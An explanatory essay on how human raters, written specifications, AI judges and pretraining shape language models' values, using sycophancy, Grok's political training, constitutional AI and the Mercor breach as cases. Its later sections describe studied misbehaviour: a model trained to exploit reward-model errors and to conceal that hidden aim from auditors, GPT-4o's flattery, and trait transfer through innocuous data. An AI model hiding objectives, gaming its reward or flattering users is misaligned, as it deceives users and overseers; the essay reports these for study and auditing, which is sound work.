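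The choice of vendor may matter too. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta wrote that different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. It was referring to example answers, of which it had commissioned 27,540 through vendors to use instead of millions of examples from outside datasets. Meta may have compared models trained on different vendors' data, which would be strong evidence, but it published no figures and named no vendors. It also didn't specify whether the models differed in accuracy, tone or willingness to answer. Meta had no reason to invent the problem, so it evidently did find differences between vendors, but this is little evidence about their effect on values.

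### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Raters often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes rightly, because it contains more. *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, tested how far length alone could explain the benefits of human feedback. Training models with a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary reward models had achieved. However, the improvement was assessed by an AI judge, which may also have been biased towards long answers. This controlled change to the reward shows how much a shared preference for length could do, but the study didn't compare raters with and without that preference.

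Small preferences about formatting seem to work in a similar way. Juzek and Ward cite research on bold type and emojis in which slight differences in the preference data substantially changed how models wrote.

In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones, then asked crowdworkers to mark the factual errors. The workers were more likely to overlook errors in assertive answers. This is good evidence that tone affects raters' judgement, because the researchers varied it deliberately. They found only preliminary evidence that human feedback makes the models themselves more assertive.

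Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, has received the most attention. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a public set of human preference comparisons and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the strongest predictors of which reply raters chose. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models, which often had the same bias.

But human ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's models was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that further training against the reward model increased some kinds and reduced others. Contractors may have written flattering example answers, or the model may have picked up the habit from the internet, where people who share an opinion tend to talk to each other. Ratings therefore probably strengthen an existing tendency,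 by an amount that depends on the guidelines.

Contractors' ratings are a different source of human feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. A contractor is usually paid to judge replies to strangers, under guidelines that may tell her to penalise flattery, while users judge replies to themselves. Praise for a business plan is easier to see through, and to resent, when the plan is someone else's. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed personal conflicts with chatbots rated flattering replies as higher in quality and wanted to use those chatbots again.

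User feedback contributed to the best-known failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so excessively that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update.

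This before-and-after comparison is messy because the update combined several changes. But OpenAI is better placed than anyone to explain what happened, and it doesn't blame contractors. If contractors' ratings made up much of the main reward signal, which OpenAI didn't specify, those ratings were helping to restrain the flattery.

### Grok and political instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok should be a good test of whether political guidelines work. Elon Musk wanted an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, describes what xAI told the people who trained it. The company had more control over these in-house "tutors" than a lab has over a vendor's contractors.

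Every new tutor had to read a document with ten principles, which included being unbiased, not following popular narratives uncritically and not moralising. It told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless the user raised them, including racism, antisemitism and political or climate activism. In one of its sample questions, Grok had to give "a hard yes" when asked whether racism can affect white people, and an answer about the effects of racism on marginalised groups was a violation. Another sample question was whether misgendering people or nuclear war would do more harm. In the approved answer, Grok called misgendering "hurtful and disrespectful" but pointed out the difference in scale.

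On a separate project about "political neutrality", tutors wrote challenging questions on subjects such as feminism and socialism and adjusted Grok's answers. Four workers thought xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. One worker who spoke to Business Insider described the aim as a "MAGA version of ChatGPT" and believed the training process filtered out tutors with left-leaning views. If so, xAI changed its raters and guidelines at the same time, and no outsider could separate the effects. Another employee, with previous industry experience, called the project "very normal work".

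Later measurements of Grok don't match the tutors' guidelines well. FlowingData (2025) summarises a test by The New York Times, which put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Race and gender are prominent in the guidelines, so if the tutors' ratings had driven the change, a shift to the right would have been most likely on social issues. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, among the major models released by late summer 2025, Grok was judged the most left-wing on contentious questions.

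The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 with more than two dozen political questions that researchers had designed to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures:

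| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

There were so few questions that the gap between Claude and Grok amounts to about one answer. Grok did give more right-leaning answers than any other model, and on trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on certain topics. It adds that simply dividing positions into left and right can mislead, because some of the right-leaning ones conflict with scientific consensus. Gab, a right-wing social network, claims to have built its model Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning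 ones.

The tutors may still have influenced Grok, though the evidence for this is only a partial resemblance. Without them, Grok might have scored 70%, like DeepSeek's model. No version of Grok trained without the guidelines is available for comparison, and the Post ran its test more than a year after the document leaked, so xAI may have rewritten it by then.

An experiment before the November 2026 midterm elections seems to suggest the opposite. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026) describes how the research group Convovo asked two models which candidate to vote for in 479 American races, three times each. Convovo accessed the models through their developer interfaces, let them search the web and told them not to evade the question. When the models picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time (952 of 1,038) and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat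 97% of the time (1,082 of 1,111).

Choosing a candidate is a different task from arguing about policy, and this was a newer version of Grok than the Post had tested. The settings also mattered. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it can't tell which one made Grok refuse. The ordinary chat apps for both models declined the original question. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the political slant in the midterm experiment to the models' choice of sources and topics. Tutors' ratings might influence which sources a model relies on, but they can't explain why the same version of Grok endorses Republicans under some conditions and nobody under others.

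System prompts can change a chatbot's politics even faster. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company adds before the user's first message, and staff can rewrite it in an afternoon without collecting any ratings. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the Fourth of July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims, after which it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. A few months earlier, xAI's chief engineer had blamed a former OpenAI employee after Grok blocked answers about misinformation spread by Musk and Donald Trump (Fortune, 2025). When Fortune tried the same prompts, Grok replied that Musk does amplify disinformation. Because the restriction could be removed so quickly, it probably didn't come from thousands of ratings.

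Even the tutors' guidelines could have affected Grok without the tutors' involvement. CBS News notes that developers can have either human reviewers or AI systems use such manuals to grade a chatbot's answers. To isolate the tutors' influence, xAI would have to compare versions of Grok from before and after their ratings, with no system prompt or web search, and outsiders have no access to those versions. The Decoder suggests a simpler reason why Grok still leans left on many questions: it probably learned from much the same text as its rivals, or even from their outputs, and a few thousand tutors' corrections may not have been enough to undo that.

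## Do written principles and AI feedback replace contractors' values?

xAI tried to shape Grok's values through a team of tutors, and the results were mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on writing theirs down. Each company publishes a behaviour specification, a statement of how its models should behave, and uses models to do much of the teaching. If this works well enough, it may hardly matter who the contractors are.

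### The case against contractors' influence

Employees of the AI companies write the specifications. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and that anyone at OpenAI can propose changes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names data contractors as authors.

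Models can apply written principles far faster than people can, and if the lab changes a rule, the models can relabel a million replies without anyone buying new ratings. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that human-led methods are costly, have diminishing returns and tend to encode biases.

Labs now pay experts mostly for their professional skills. A petroleum engineer who reconstructs a drilling report, for example, teaches a model about that kind of document. Her views on religion or politics needn't affect what the model learns any more than a textbook author's would affect what students learn.

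This argument is convincing for refusals, since OpenAI's written rules led to fewer needless refusals than human safety ratings did. Whether it extends to other behaviour depends on how the training works.

### How Anthropic trains on a constitution

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in December 2022. They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to rate which answers were harmful, so they wrote short principles and had models apply them. Their requests were mostly attempts to provoke a harmful answer, but the question about the dizzy father shows the steps just as well:

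1. The model drafts a reply, such as "Yes, he should stop the tablets." It receives a principle about avoiding harm and criticises its own draft, perhaps because stopping suddenly could send his blood pressure back up. It then rewrites the reply to advise phoning the prescriber first. The researchers repeated this with several principles.
2. Engineers fine-tune a model on the rewritten replies.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two new replies to each request. A judge model reads them with a randomly chosen principle and estimates which is better. If it gives reply A a probability of 80%, the comparison goes into the data as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.
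4. Engineers train a reward model on these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then raises the assistant's score.

The judge in step 3 supplies AI feedback, meaning judgements made by a model instead of a person. But Bai and colleagues used it only for harmlessness. Their reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the comparisons. The model that drafted and revised the replies in step 1 had also learned to be helpful from human ratings. Much of what concerns the father's family, such as how frank or reassuring a reply should be, falls under helpfulness.

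Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, explains its reasoning at length and keeps firm rules for a few dangers such as bioweapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training to create synthetic data and rank responses. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Claude's training data includes the text itself and chat sessions that Claude simulates.

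In the preface to *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Amanda Askell, one of the two lead authors, gave Lawfare a similar account but acknowledged that training is hard and can produce unintended behaviour. The number of human comparisons Anthropic still uses is not public, but it was using contractors in 2025, when Surge's workers were trying to make Claude sound more human.

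### How OpenAI trains on its rules

OpenAI originally expected contractors to help teach its specification. An online copy of the 2024 draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Specifications*, describes it as guidance for researchers and data annotators who create human-feedback data. OpenAI based parts of the draft on documents it already used for that work, so the first Model Spec was partly a public version of raters' guidelines.

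In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a training method that needs no human-written answers. Suppose a user asks how people break into office buildings, and OpenAI's rules allow general information but no working instructions. A reasoning model without safety training receives the question and the text of the relevant rule, reasons about how the rule applies, and then answers. A judge model that also has the rule scores the result, and engineers keep only high-scoring results.

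The engineers then delete the rule from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning still refers to the rule, the model learns to recall the rule when it isn't in the prompt. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the rule. The judge isn't given the model's reasoning at this point, because rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to write whatever earns a high score.

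OpenAI now describes this method as helpful but "not a complete solution". It explained in March 2026 that safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques. It also admits that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, which it treats as a serious bug. Contractors' ratings could cause this, although OpenAI doesn't identify the data responsible. Outsiders may not be able to check all the rules, since OpenAI (2025) noted in an earlier version of the Spec that the public text may not include every detail.

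### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

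OpenAI's revised Model Spec relies more on the model's judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this and has promised to share results later, so outsiders don't yet know whether people, models or both will judge the hard cases.

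Examples in the Spec could settle some of those cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult choices. In the father's case, any reader of the Spec would reject "double the dose". Harm minimization and care both favour phoning today, but respect for human agency might favour explaining the risk and letting the family decide. The list alone doesn't weigh these values against each other, so someone or something else has to.

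OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, which is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. The old Spec had sections on being curious and loving humanity. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and he has a point, because advice can answer a frightened son correctly without treating him as someone to care about. The new value of care may cover some of this, but the Spec now gives the model less direction on how warm to be.

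### Where contractors' judgements remain

A judge model learns what "harm" and "care" mean partly from human ratings. If Anthropic trains Claude models on replies that Claude has ranked, a preference that an early model picked up from raters can persist after those raters' contracts end. This follows from the method, but the strength of the inherited preference is unknown. The experiment with reversed HealthBench criteria suggested that AI judges have standards of their own, but it can't show whether those standards came from ratings or from pretraining.

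People also choose and check the AI judges. Suppose a lab tests several judge models on 500 replies that its experts have rated, picks the one that agrees with them most, and uses it to label 10 million comparisons, or 20,000 for each expert rating. If many of the 500 ratings depend on tone or caution, the lab will have selected a judge that shares its experts' tastes, as could have happened with the Thai bar exam.

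Professional rubrics are the strongest objection to the claim that written specifications have replaced contractors' values. Under the new Spec, care includes following relevant professional norms, but OpenAI can't list the norms of every profession. A physician could deduct 3 points or 9 for an unnecessary trip to the emergency department and comply with all five values either way. Anthropic aims to keep all training consistent with its constitution, but both rubrics could meet that standard too. The documents rule out some rubrics and leave the choice among the rest to the expert, her reviewer and the grading model.

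Still, nobody has shown that a physician's attitude to risk carries over into a commercial model, and labs may rewrite or reweight the rubrics they buy. Specifications leave room for contractors' values to influence a model, but the argument that those values do so is based mostly on how training works.

The evidence on tone is more direct. OpenAI was still paying for Project Lily's ratings of tone in 2026, long after it had methods for training on written rules. It would have little reason to buy so many ratings if it could get the tone it wanted from a document and a judge model, although it may use the ratings only to test its models.

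### A documented mixture

Labs don't publish how they combine human and AI judgements, but the Chinese company Skywork AI did for its Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and used 26 million of them for training.

In the first stage, a language model described each comparison, including how controversial it was and what a good reply should contain, and wrote a guideline for judging it. People corrected these descriptions for a small set and gave the final verdicts. They could consult search engines and chatbots but couldn't let a chatbot decide.

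The researchers tested their reward model on this human-checked set. For each comparison the model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar ones from the unchecked pool, and for each one it got right with 75% confidence, they fetched two. A group of language models then labelled the new comparisons, using similar human-checked ones as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons.

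The second stage involved no human labelling. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked data helped sort through the remaining tens of millions of comparisons.

People checked only some of the comparisons from the first stage, which made up about 4% of the 26 million. But their verdicts served as examples for the AI judges, showed where the reward model was weak, and determined which version of it filtered everything else. AI also influenced those verdicts, since people made them using machine-written guidelines and often with a chatbot's help.

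The number of human labels is therefore a poor measure of human influence. A lab could cut its human ratings by 96% and still depend on the remaining raters for the direction of the whole dataset. However, Skywork aimed to score well on benchmarks, and its paper doesn't trace any particular value from the annotators to a finished assistant.

### What pretraining leaves behind

A model has some leanings before it is trained on any ratings or specification. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-word answer.

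Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". The same group had earlier compared reward models that one developer trained on both bases with the same preference data. The top answer was a form of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. The researchers found the same leanings in the Llama and Gemma models after pretraining alone.

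They then trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that overcoming the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that wasn't enough for models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned further towards relationships than Gemma did. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

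The pretrained model can influence the assistant both as its starting point and as the base of the reward model. If an inherited bias makes the reward model score one reply just 0.1 points higher than another, training with a typical drift penalty (β = 0.1) multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by about 2.7, on top of any advantage it had in the starting model.

These results show limits to what raters can change. The same limits probably apply to specifications, because a judge model that applies a written principle also began as a pretrained model. But Christian and colleagues didn't test such judges. They trained reward models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a preference for the word "freedom" is very different from advice about a blood-pressure tablet. Large labs may also have enough comparisons to close the gap, since Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2 in 2023.

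A written constitution doesn't produce uniform values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values, such as emotional warmth or rigour, that Claude expressed in 300,000 conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value, and that each Claude model reflects slightly different character training and many other fine-tuning decisions. Differences between languages might come from pretraining text, later training data or what people ask.

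### Where particular behaviours come from

In the table below, "specification" means a lab's written rules mostly determine the behaviour, even if models do the teaching. "AI feedback" means the judge models' tendencies seem to matter more than the rules they apply.

| Behaviour | Main source, on public evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with weapons or serious crimes | Specification | Good. Both labs have published methods for teaching such rules, but not the full mix of data they use now. |
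| Refusing harmless requests | Contractors, where human ratings taught refusals | Fairly good for OpenAI's 2024 experiment. Nobody outside the labs knows for current models. |
| GPT-4o's extreme flattery in April 2025 | Users | Good, because OpenAI blamed a reward based on users' feedback, though other changes contributed. |
| Everyday agreement with a user's opinions | Pretraining and contractors | Moderate. Ratings often reward an existing habit, but nobody outside knows the shares. |
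| Including every relevant point at the cost of brevity | AI feedback, combined with one-sided rubrics | Good for small experimental models only. |
| Warmth and conversational manner | Contractors, following the lab's guidelines | Weak. OpenAI buys these ratings, but their effect on ChatGPT is unknown. |
| How readily a model sends people to a doctor | Nobody outside the labs knows | Physicians' rubrics, guidelines and specifications could all contribute. |
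| What an adviser volunteers without being asked | Nobody outside the labs knows | Experts' rubrics are a likely source, because specifications give little detail. |
| Valuing freedom over love, or the reverse | Pretraining | Good for open reward models, untested for commercial assistants. |
| Political leaning | Nobody outside the labs knows | Pretraining is a plausible main source, but system prompts and web search also change the answers. |
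| Expressing different values in different languages | Nobody outside the labs knows | Anthropic has measured differences, but no public experiment separates the causes. |

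## How much can a lab find out about the data it buys?

A lab can investigate things that outsiders can't, because it has both the model and the data used to train it. But it usually buys that data finished. By the time a rubric about the dizzy father arrives, the vendor has chosen the physician, answered her questions, sent her draft to a reviewer and perhaps discarded the work of a colleague who disagreed with her. A lab that wants to know why its model is so cautious may need information that the vendor never passed on.

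### What the lab sees and what the vendor keeps

Labs and vendors keep their contracts confidential, so outsiders have to work out who holds what from company statements, lawsuits and leaks.

How much a lab can find out depends largely on whose software the contractors use. After a security breach in March 2026, Mercor (2026) said that many of its customers use their own platforms instead of Mercor's. A lab that runs its own platform can log every draft, score and pause, along with an ID number for each worker. If the vendor runs the platform, the lab sees only what the vendor passes on.

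Some labs may see much more. Contractors suing Mercor allege that it monitored their computers and shared the data with clients, and that it passed their background checks to its partners, as Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal. Mercor strongly disputes these claims and calls them speculative.

| Information | Does the lab have it? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers, ratings and rubrics | Yes | The lab pays for them |
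| Time per task and worker numbers | Probably, on its own platform | Mercor's description of its customers' platforms |
| Computer monitoring and background checks | Disputed | The lawsuits against Mercor |
| Instructions that the vendor adds | Not always | Anthropic says it didn't know about Surge's list of websites |
| Ratings that the vendor threw out | Only if the vendor reports them | NVIDIA knew, because it filtered HelpSteer2 together with Scale |
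| Other companies in the chain | Unclear | Scale once asked Mercor for 1,200 engineers |

Discarded ratings may be the most serious gap. In the earlier example of gold tasks with a disputed answer, only about 330 of 1,000 raters remained. A lab that receives only their ratings will see a clear majority for caution. The file will not show that about 670 others took part, or that most of them would have chosen differently.

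### The Mercor breach

The Mercor breach gave outsiders an unusual look at the data a vendor holds. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

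Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

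If those figures are right, nearly three quarters of the stolen data would identify contractors but reveal little about how any lab trains a model. Slack messages and tickets are more likely to contain labs' secrets, because managers use them to explain what a client wants. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed several companies' data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. Mercor says the effect on customer information was "very limited", because so many customers use their own platforms. Mercor has reason to play down the breach because it wants to keep its clients, and the gang has reason to exaggerate the value of the data it is auctioning.

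Mercor had been working for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. Whatever the hackers took, someone with access to all of Mercor's projects could have compared what these competitors wanted from their models, which none of the labs could do.

Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation. *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* (Teiss) reports that Meta later ended the relationship as part of its security review. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have stayed, since *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed both, along with Google, as customers in July. In June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's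 departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Any company would investigate after a breach like this, but the labs would have had much less to find out if they had kept complete records of what they sent to Mercor and what Mercor's staff wrote about their projects.

### What random checks can find

A lab that distrusts a delivery can have its own experts recheck a random sample of it. Suppose one rubric in 1,000 contains a serious error. The chance that a sample of 1,000 rubrics includes no bad ones is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad rubric, the lab has to check about 3,000.

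| Share of bad items | Chance that 1,000 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |

This is affordable. If each check takes an hour and costs $85, the lab would spend $255,000 on 3,000 checks, which is 0.3% of the wages for the 100,000-rubric order described earlier. However, that order would contain 100 bad rubrics, and the checks would find only about three of them. The lab would learn that it had a problem but would still have to train on the other 97 or recheck everything. The calculation also assumes that the checker always recognises a bad rubric. If she notices only half, the lab needs 6,000 checks.

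A lab can check data much more efficiently if each rubric is labeled with its writer's worker number. Suppose 1,000 contractors wrote 100 rubrics each, and one careless contractor wrote all 100 of the bad ones. A random sample of 1,000 rubrics would include none of his 37% of the time. Checking one rubric from each contractor takes the same amount of work and is certain to include one of his. The lab can't do this if the vendor removes worker numbers from its deliveries.

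A shared preference is harder to find than an error, because no single item is wrong. Any physician might reasonably prefer the reply that tells the father's family to phone today. A lab can only notice that the vendor's physicians choose such replies more often than some other group does. If the other group is known to split evenly and the vendor's physicians choose caution 52% of the time, the number of comparisons the lab needs is

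n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the lab an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Usually nobody knows the other group's exact split either, so the lab has to measure both and needs about 9,800 comparisons from each group.

| Share choosing caution, against 50% | Comparisons needed from each group | Cautious replies after training, β = 0.1 |
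|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 | 60% |
| 52% | 9,800 | 69% |
| 55% | 1,600 | 88% |
| 69% | 100 | Over 99.9% |

The last column uses the formulas from the earlier example with two pools of raters. A lab could easily detect the lopsided pool that the disputed gold tasks produced if it sent the same 100 questions to a second vendor that filtered its raters differently. It would probably miss a shift to 52%, although training could turn that shift into a visible habit in the model. These numbers hold only if the comparisons are independent, so a lab needs more comparisons if a few raters supply most of the judgements.

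The reference group also has its own tastes. If physicians at two vendors differ by two points, the lab still has to decide which vendor's physicians it wants its model to resemble.

### Looking for patterns across a dataset

The sampling calculation assumes that the lab already suspects the data favors caution. The data might instead favor length, jokes, headings or something nobody has thought of, so researchers have built tools that search a dataset for the preferences it contains.

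One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each piece of data using a few features out of many. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, converts each reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The autoencoder turns this list into features that a person can read, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". The researchers then select the features that best predict which reply people prefer. Across six widely used datasets, five to ten features accounted for much of the signal about which reply people preferred.

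In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach and distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both replies in every pair send the user to a doctor, the ratings contain no information about when an assistant should do so, however many ratings the lab buys. They also found that a small number of readable features account for most of the signal in seven datasets. Raters' tastes varied with the setting; Reddit users, for example, favoured jokes and informality, while raters for two other datasets marked them down.

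A lab could run such a tool on deliveries from two vendors and compare the results. But the tool is best at finding preferences that affect many comparisons. If only one comparison in 20 has replies that differ in caution, the lab needs about 98,000 comparisons to get 4,900 useful ones. And if the lab tests 100 features with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, around five will look significant by chance. Lowering the risk per feature to 0.05% prevents most of these false alarms but raises the number of useful comparisons needed from 4,900 to about 11,700.

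Another approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derives written principles from preference data, the reverse of Anthropic's method of training a model on principles. A language model reads comparisons and proposes principles that would explain the raters' choices. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them against the data and drops those that perform badly. The remaining principles form a short "constitution", which should let another model reproduce the raters' choices.

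The method predicts raters' choices only moderately well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested it on three public datasets with six sets of models. A model given the list of principles predicted 64.5% of choices it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. No list could reach 100%, because raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, but much of the error rate of about 35% could come from preferences that the list omits.

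The lists are also ambiguous. When the researchers compared giving a model the whole list with counting each principle as a vote, the two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. If a list includes both "prefer the reply with more safety warnings" and "prefer the shorter reply", the two principles favor different replies to the dizzy father. The list doesn't specify which matters more, so the model that applies it has to decide. Different models applying the same principle agreed on the better reply 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model applied it twice. An improved procedure that rewrote weak principles raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but accuracy rose by only one point.

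Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different lists can predict the same data equally well. So if a lab gets "values caution" from one vendor's ratings and "values thoroughness" from another's, the physicians may differ, or the two phrases may describe the same habit. Counting the choices directly, with the sample sizes above, is a better test, though the list is useful for deciding what to count.

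These tools describe what raters chose, but a lab may care more about how those choices will change its model. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a method for predicting this. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, then prompt it to avoid the trait, and record the difference in its internal activity. This difference, which they call a persona vector, gives a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. They then measure how much further each training answer lies in that direction than the answer the model would have written itself. Datasets with a larger gap tended to shift the trained model further towards the trait, and the method also found individual examples that a language-model filter had missed.

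A lab could in principle build such a direction for "sends people to hospital readily" and use it to check every physician's example answers before training. But the tests used small open models, and many of the datasets contained deliberate flaws, such as bad medical advice. The method also works only for traits that somebody has thought to define, and it examines written answers, so a lab can't apply it directly to a rubric.

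### An audit with and without the training data

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, one team trained a model with a secret flaw, and four other teams tried to find it without being told what to look for (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The first team trained the model on machine-written articles, memos and abstracts about 52 fictional errors that reward models make. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to replies that recommend seeing a doctor. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, which the team hadn't rewarded, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. Finally, the team trained it not to admit this aim.

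Three of the investigating teams received the model and a sample of its training data, much as a lab's own staff would. All three found the hidden aim after discovering the few documents that described the errors. The fastest team found these documents with a sparse autoencoder, but a simpler text search would also have worked. The fourth team could only question the model through a developer interface and did not find the aim.

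Almost everyone outside a lab is in the fourth team's position, including customers, journalists and most academics. They might notice that a model rarely tells anyone to see a doctor, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a hidden aim, training data from relaxed physicians or a guideline against preachy answers.

A later experiment suggests that better questions wouldn't have helped the fourth team much. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama and had Claude interrogate it in 100 conversations. The model often confessed its aim before it learned to conceal it, but almost never afterwards, even when Claude knew about the supposed errors and asked about them. Two indirect techniques also failed, one of which was having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Marks and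 colleagues had some success with both techniques in a follow-up study of their own model, revealing information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

The game can't show how much of the three teams' success came from the data alone, because they also had access to the model's internals. It also involved only four teams, which differed in background and size.

Unlike the planted flaw, contractors' influence probably wouldn't be deliberately concealed from an outsider, because no lab is likely to train its model to hide the fact that physicians made it cautious. But the model may also be unable to reveal that influence, because its training text need not mention the physicians. The three successful teams were looking for documents that stated the errors outright. A lab's own investigators would have a harder task, because they might be looking for a mild preference spread across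 10,000 ratings. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such explicit documents may have made the game unrealistically easy, and that some techniques may work less well when a behaviour has more diffuse causes.

### When reading the data reveals nothing

Some influences don't appear in the text. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

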